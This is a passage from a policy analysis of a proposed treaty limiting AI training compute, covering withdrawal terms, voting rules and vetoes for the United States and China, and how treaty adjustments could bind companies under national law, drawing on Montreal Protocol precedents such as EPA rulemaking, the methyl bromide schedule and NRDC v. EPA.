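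The draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. A party may withdraw only if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula borrowed from arms control. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If it later seems to be developing superintelligence, other states may sabotage or bomb its facilities. It isn't clear that losing a vote would count as an extraordinary event, and disputes about such clauses can last for decades. According to Finke, the United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

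For most countries, these terms would amount to giving up advanced AI. Even a milder treaty could copy the ozone trade bans and stop members from selling chips to states that leave. That would hurt China badly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

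The United States is in a stronger position but still depends on other countries, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 notes. A trade ban would hurt the United States a great deal if Taiwan enforced it, but Taiwan might not enforce one against the country it relies on for its defence. Nobody could force a nuclear power to hand over its data centres.

If the United States left, it would also hurt the other members. The treaty would cover 28 per cent of the compute it had covered before, and China would have little reason to stay. The American threat to leave is therefore close to a veto under any voting rule. Bélanger and Morin suggest that some powerful states accept Hard Majority procedures because their departure would do so much damage that they can expect the others to back down.

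A formal veto would let the United States block a reduction in the compute threshold without leaving the treaty. Leaving a safety treaty is public and more politically damaging than voting no, so a president who had to leave to escape a modest reduction might well accept the reduction. A formal veto removes that pressure, which is its main drawback.

### A rule both leading states might sign

The most promising arrangement gives the United States and China a veto over departures from the schedule but not over the schedule itself. If the original text lowers the threshold by a factor of three each year, both governments will have ratified those exact numbers, and neither can stop the reductions by voting no. A majority requirement among the compute-rich states gives the eight middle states some protection.

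The treaty should name the United States and China rather than define them by their share of compute. China's share could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent depending on the measure, and no government would accept a veto it could lose when a research group revised its estimates. The disadvantage is that a third country that acquired a tenth of the world's compute would need an amendment to get the same veto, and the United States or China could decline to ratify it.

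Pauses need a separate voting rule, and an ordinary double majority should be enough to postpone a reduction for a year. If either leading state could veto a pause, it could keep the threshold falling just to hurt the other's companies, even when everyone else agreed that progress had slowed.

> The threshold falls each year as set out in Annex B, without a vote. The Parties shall make every effort to adopt any adjustment by consensus. If those efforts fail, they may adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting that includes a majority of the Annex A Parties present and voting. An adjustment fails if the United States or China votes against it, unless its only effect is to postpone a scheduled reduction by up to one year. A Party may withdraw by written notice to the Depositary. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the Depositary receives the notice.

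Under this clause, the 48 to 12 vote fails because the United States opposes the proposal. With American and Chinese support, the proposal would pass even if 20 states opposed it, provided no more than four of them were compute-rich. If the threshold already stood at 10²⁵ FLOP under the schedule, it would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ the following year anyway, so the American veto would delay nearly all of the reduction by at most a year.

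The arrangement works badly if compute requirements suddenly fall much faster than the schedule assumed. Either China or the United States could then block a faster reduction indefinitely, and the other members could only try to persuade it. The two governments may also reject the schedule, since they could not prevent an automatic reduction by doing nothing. They might accept it more readily if the first few reductions were small.

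## Making a voted change bind companies at home

If the parties to the Montreal Protocol lower a limit and a government does nothing, that government breaks the treaty, but its companies can legally carry on as before because only national law binds them.

A government that acts late on a limit for ozone-depleting substances can often catch up, because the limit applies to the national total for the whole year and the government can allow less in the remaining months. Acting late on a compute threshold is harder to correct, because a company that legally trained a model under the old national threshold will still have that model after the new threshold takes effect.

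### How US law follows the Protocol

The United States controls ozone-depleting chemicals through the Clean Air Act, which Congress amended in 1990 to carry out the Protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives each company allowances to produce or import a certain amount, based on its past business. When a limit falls, EPA issues fewer allowances.

Congress provided for future adjustments in the Clean Air Act, which defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto". Section 606 requires EPA to set a faster schedule in any of three cases: the science shows that one may be necessary, substitutes make one practicable, or the parties have changed the Protocol to require one. EPA must invite public comment first. Anyone may petition EPA to act. It then has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, another year to issue the rule. Under another provision,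 the stricter of the Act and the Protocol governs where the two conflict.

When the parties brought forward the CFC phase-out in 1992, these provisions let EPA tighten the US limits without another vote in Congress. The Act's own table would have let companies produce CFCs at 65 per cent of their baseline in 1994 and 40 per cent in 1996. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) cut these limits to 25 per cent and zero, matching the adjustment.

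EPA has carried out other adjustments through later rules also titled *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, including a 1999 rule for methyl bromide and a 2009 rule for HCFCs.

| Step | 1992 adjustments | 1997 methyl bromide adjustment | 2007 HCFC adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties adopt it | November 1992 | September 1997 | September 2007 |
| It enters into force | 22 September 1993 | June 1998 | 14 May 2008 |
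| EPA proposes a rule | 18 March 1993 | 25 February 1999 | 23 December 2008 |
| EPA publishes the final rule | 10 December 1993 | 1 June 1999 | 15 December 2009 |
| First new limit applies | 1 January 1994 | 1 January 1999 | 1 January 2010 |
| US rule takes effect | 1 January 1994 | 1 July 1999 | 1 January 2010 |

EPA took four to twelve months to put a proposed rule into effect. It met two of the three deadlines, with about three weeks to spare in 1993 and about two in 2009. The margin was narrow again in December 2019, when the agency signed its HCFC rule for the 2020s with 13 days left before the next limit applied, according to EPA's *Final Rule 2020 HCFC Allocation*.

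EPA had a good reason to meet the 2010 deadline. Its existing regulations allowed companies to produce and import the two main HCFCs only until the end of 2009, so without a new rule the legal amount would have dropped to zero. The chemical industry therefore needed the agency to finish on time. In 1999, by contrast, the existing rule let companies keep using methyl bromide at 100 per cent of the baseline until EPA acted, and EPA was six months late.

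A compute treaty would leave much less time. Under the faster timetable suggested earlier, a new threshold takes effect three months after the vote, so even the quickest EPA rule discussed here would have been a month late.

### How Congress froze the methyl bromide schedule

US law can also be stricter than the treaty. When EPA listed methyl bromide in 1993, the Clean Air Act required production to end within about seven years, so the agency set a date of 1 January 2001. In 1997 the parties chose 2005 for developed countries. American farmers stood to lose the pesticide four years before their foreign competitors. Calvin Dooley, a congressman and walnut farmer from California, pointed out the gap at a House hearing.

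Congress closed the gap on 21 October 1998 in a large spending law. Vic Fazio, another California congressman, had added the provision to an agriculture bill at the last minute, according to Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group that opposed the change. The provision, codified in the U.S. Code, barred EPA from ending production before 2005 and required it to follow a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

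The fixed date meant that EPA could not apply any later tightening without a new statute. If the parties had moved the ban from 2005 to 2003, the United States would have been bound under international law, but EPA could not have enforced the earlier date. Lawyers might have argued that the stricter provision still governed under the Act's general rule on conflicts, but a court would probably have rejected that, because the words "not more stringent than" would then have had no effect. The parties never moved the date up, so the question didn't arise.

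Congress acted 13 months after the adjustment, which is fast for a statute, to relax a limit that farmers disliked. One lesson for compute is that a national law should follow the treaty when the parties loosen a limit as well as when they tighten it. If the parties paused a scheduled reduction in the threshold but American law kept reducing it, US developers would have the same complaint as the farmers, and Congress might again freeze the link altogether.

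### NRDC v. EPA

The main American court case on the Protocol concerns exemptions from the methyl bromide ban. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could be new production or imports and the rest had to come from stocks. The parties also said that each country should take its available stocks into account and allow new production only when those stocks were insufficient.

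EPA authorised the full amounts that December. It also let farmers without a critical use buy from existing stocks. It declined to disclose how large the stocks were, but the evidence suggested that they were at least as large as the American exemption for the year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which allows critical-use exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". An expert for NRDC estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

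In August 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against NRDC. Randolph (2006) wrote for the court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. He considered the Protocol an agreement to agree because it left the details of the exemption for later. He concluded that the later decisions were political commitments, for governments to enforce through negotiation. He thought the parties saw them the same way, because they had met again after EPA's rule took effect and had not accused the United States of non-compliance.

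He also worried that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, after which diplomats agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody would think that American drivers had to obey it. The court chose a reading of the Act and the Protocol that avoided the constitutional question, so it did not rule that such a delegation would be unconstitutional.

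The third judge on the panel, Harry Edwards, agreed with the result but stressed that the ruling was narrow. The decisions didn't interpret any unclear words in the Protocol, and nothing in it suggested that national courts should enforce the decisions. He did not want the ruling to settle whether American courts must follow the judgments of international tribunals.

Randolph noted in a footnote that NRDC and EPA agreed the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the case doesn't settle whether courts can enforce an adjustment. Supporters of enforcement would have much more to rely on than NRDC did, because adjustments bind all parties under the Protocol and the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol includes them.

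### The argument over delegation

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that the parties' decisions are only political. Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation when the parties negotiated the exemptions, argued in his Opinio Juris piece *NRDC v. EPA* that the court had overlooked the obvious possibility that a decision can bind the United States under international law even if American courts cannot enforce it. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force, and he feared that other courts would treat the rules of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization the same way.

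Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, called the speed-limit analogy irrelevant because the countries in Randolph's example never agreed that later meetings could set speed limits, whereas the Protocol explicitly says that the parties will decide the exemptions. This is a good point, but Cotter is less convincing when he quotes the Protocol that decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", because that sentence is about adjustments, not exemptions.

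On the other side, *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes delegation to an American agency from delegation to a foreign body that is not bound by US law or answerable to Americans. Unenumerated's *International non delegation doctrine* (2006) praises the ruling for defending the constitutional allocation of powers. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, makes the practical case for delegating, citing the Protocol to show how important international delegation can be when countries need to solve a problem together.

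The constitutional passage may matter less than this debate suggests. A case note from the American Society of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), classes it as dicta, meaning remarks that weren't necessary to the court's decision and don't bind later courts.

In a comment on Hollis's post, the legal scholar John Knox asked what the court would do if someone sued EPA for ignoring an adjustment, which is the most important question for a compute treaty. The court could hardly call an adjustment a political commitment when the treaty says it is binding. But if adjustments are law, the constitutional worry applies to them too, perhaps with more force, since they change the limits themselves.

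EPA has so far given courts a way to avoid deciding whether Congress can let foreign governments set American limits. In both 1993 and 2009, it justified its rule on all three of the grounds in section 606. It found that the science supported faster cuts and that substitutes were available, and it cited the adjustment as a further reason. A judge who doubted that Congress had this power could still have upheld either rule on EPA's own findings.

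Later rulings have not resolved the matter. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice unless Congress had made it domestic law. That supports the outcome in *NRDC v. EPA* but leaves open the status of adjustments, because Congress has legislated on those. Syfert's *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA, 464 F.3d 1 (D.C. Cir. 2006)*, a list of cases that cite the NRDC ruling, includes a 2015 decision that cited it on the separate question of who can sue.

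A 2025 case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, may be more helpful to treaty drafters. The Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures that determine what phone companies pay. It did so partly because a federal agency had the final say. A court might uphold a threshold set by an international body on the same reasoning if an American regulator had to approve it, though judges could well be more suspicious of foreign governments than of a domestic company.

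### How the European Union does it

The EU settles its position before a treaty body meets to take a decision with legal effects. The European Commission proposes the position, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopts it, usually by a weighted majority. A member state that is outvoted in the Council must therefore still support the common position at the meeting.

The EU then changes its own regulation if necessary. An EU regulation applies directly to companies in all 27 countries, so national parliaments don't have to pass it. National authorities enforce it and set the penalties. After the 2007 adjustment, the Commission proposed a new ozone regulation in August 2008, and the Parliament and Council adopted it in September 2009. It moved the end of HCFC production from 2025 to 2020 and applied from 1 January 2010, the same day as the American rule.

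The EU has often gone further than the Protocol, and when it has, an adjustment requires little or no change to EU law. For example, the European Community decided to give up CFCs a year before the 1996 deadline. EPA explained that the earlier date would cost Europe less because it depended less on CFCs for refrigeration and air conditioning.

European judges have also been more willing to enforce what treaty bodies decide. In *Sevince* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that decisions of a council set up under an agreement with Turkey were part of Community law, and that a Turkish worker could rely on some of them in a national court. The ruling doesn't make every such decision enforceable, but the court started from a very different position than Randolph did.

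The Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, but the EU would need new legislation to ban training above a treaty limit. It would also have to decide who controls military training runs, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### Three ways to link national law to the treaty

A country could write the treaty's threshold into its law in any of three ways.

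| National law | Likely time from vote to binding companies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the treaty threshold "as adjusted" | No delay beyond the treaty's own date | A court strikes down the link |
| Tells a regulator to adopt each new threshold | About 2 to 12 months | The regulator delays or refuses, or companies sue |
| States a fixed number that only the legislature can change | One to several years | The country breaks the treaty while its legislature debates |

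**An automatic link** between the treaty and domestic law is easier to write for compute than for ozone. The Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption, so someone has to divide that total among companies. DuPont alone had about half of the American CFC allowances. A compute threshold is the same for every developer and doesn't need to be divided, so a statute could prohibit training above whatever number the treaty currently sets.

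In the United States, though, an automatic link would invite the constitutional challenge that the court avoided in 2006. Foreign governments could in effect rewrite an American prohibition, possibly one that carries prison sentences. If a court struck down the link, developers would be subject to the original threshold, or to none. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the treaty's schedule of yearly reductions into the statute, as it did with the CFC table in 1990. Congress would then have enacted those reductions itself, and only votes to depart from the schedule would raise the delegation problem. Congress could also copy the floor, the ceiling and the largest permitted step, so that a judge could see how little the parties had left to decide.

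If a U.S. regulator adopts the voted change, the courts have an American decision to review. Adopting it need not be slow when the regulator has no choice about the number. In November 2000, EPA had to bring the remaining methyl bromide cuts into line with the 1998 statute. It issued *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2000) without the usual proposal, saying that Congress had left it no discretion over the schedule. The rule was due to take effect after 62 days unless someone objected within the first 30.

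The difficulty is deciding how much freedom to give the regulator. If it can reject a new threshold, the law is safer in court, but a president who dislikes the result of a vote can tell the regulator to reject it. In practice, the country could then opt out, whatever the treaty said. If the regulator must accept every new threshold, its approval is a formality, and a court may treat the law as adopting treaty changes automatically.

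**A new statute each time** carries the least legal risk but largely defeats the purpose of voting. The vote would bind the country internationally without ratification, but its companies would not be bound until the legislature acted, which can take years. For example, the existing American law on ozone-depleting chemicals gave EPA no general power to phase HFCs down, so Congress had to pass a separate law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. It did so in December 2020, more than four years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. Industry largely supported that law, and a ban on training larger AI models would probably be harder to pass.

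For the United States, a regulator with a short deadline and narrow grounds for refusal looks like the safest choice. Congress could also copy the feature that kept EPA on time in 2009 and let permission to train lapse if the regulator does nothing. A statute might say:

> No person may train an AI model above the compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and falls each year as set out in the Schedule to this Act. The Regulator shall confirm any adjustment within 30 days of its adoption, unless it exceeds the Treaty's limits on what the Parties may change by vote. A confirmed adjustment changes the threshold on the day it enters into force under the Treaty. No person may begin a training run above 10²³ FLOP without a permit from the Regulator. The Regulator may not issue permits while a decision on an adjustment is overdue.

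The last sentence gives developers a reason to want a prompt decision even when they dislike the new threshold. It is harsh, because a late decision would also delay harmless models. Congress might prefer to stop permits only for runs above the threshold the parties have adopted.

### Signs that a country has fallen behind

The simplest check is to compare the number in national law with the treaty's number on the day an adjustment takes effect, but there are usually earlier warnings. In 1999, the United States had not yet proposed a methyl bromide rule when the new limit began to apply, and a treaty secretariat could have seen the delay coming months before. A law that refers to the treaty "as in effect on" a particular date is another warning, because the country needs new legislation to follow the next vote. Permits that run past the next scheduled reduction are also a warning.

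Exemptions are harder to monitor. A country can adopt the right threshold and still allow large training runs by interpreting "safety research" or "medical use" broadly. In the methyl bromide case, outsiders could not tell whether EPA had allowed too much new production, because the agency would not publish the size of the stockpile while it was in court over releasing the figure. A compute treaty could require each government to report every permit and exemption to the secretariat within a month, with the amount of compute and the reason. The secretariat could keep commercial details confidential but publish the totals, so a country whose exemptions were growing would at least have to explain why.
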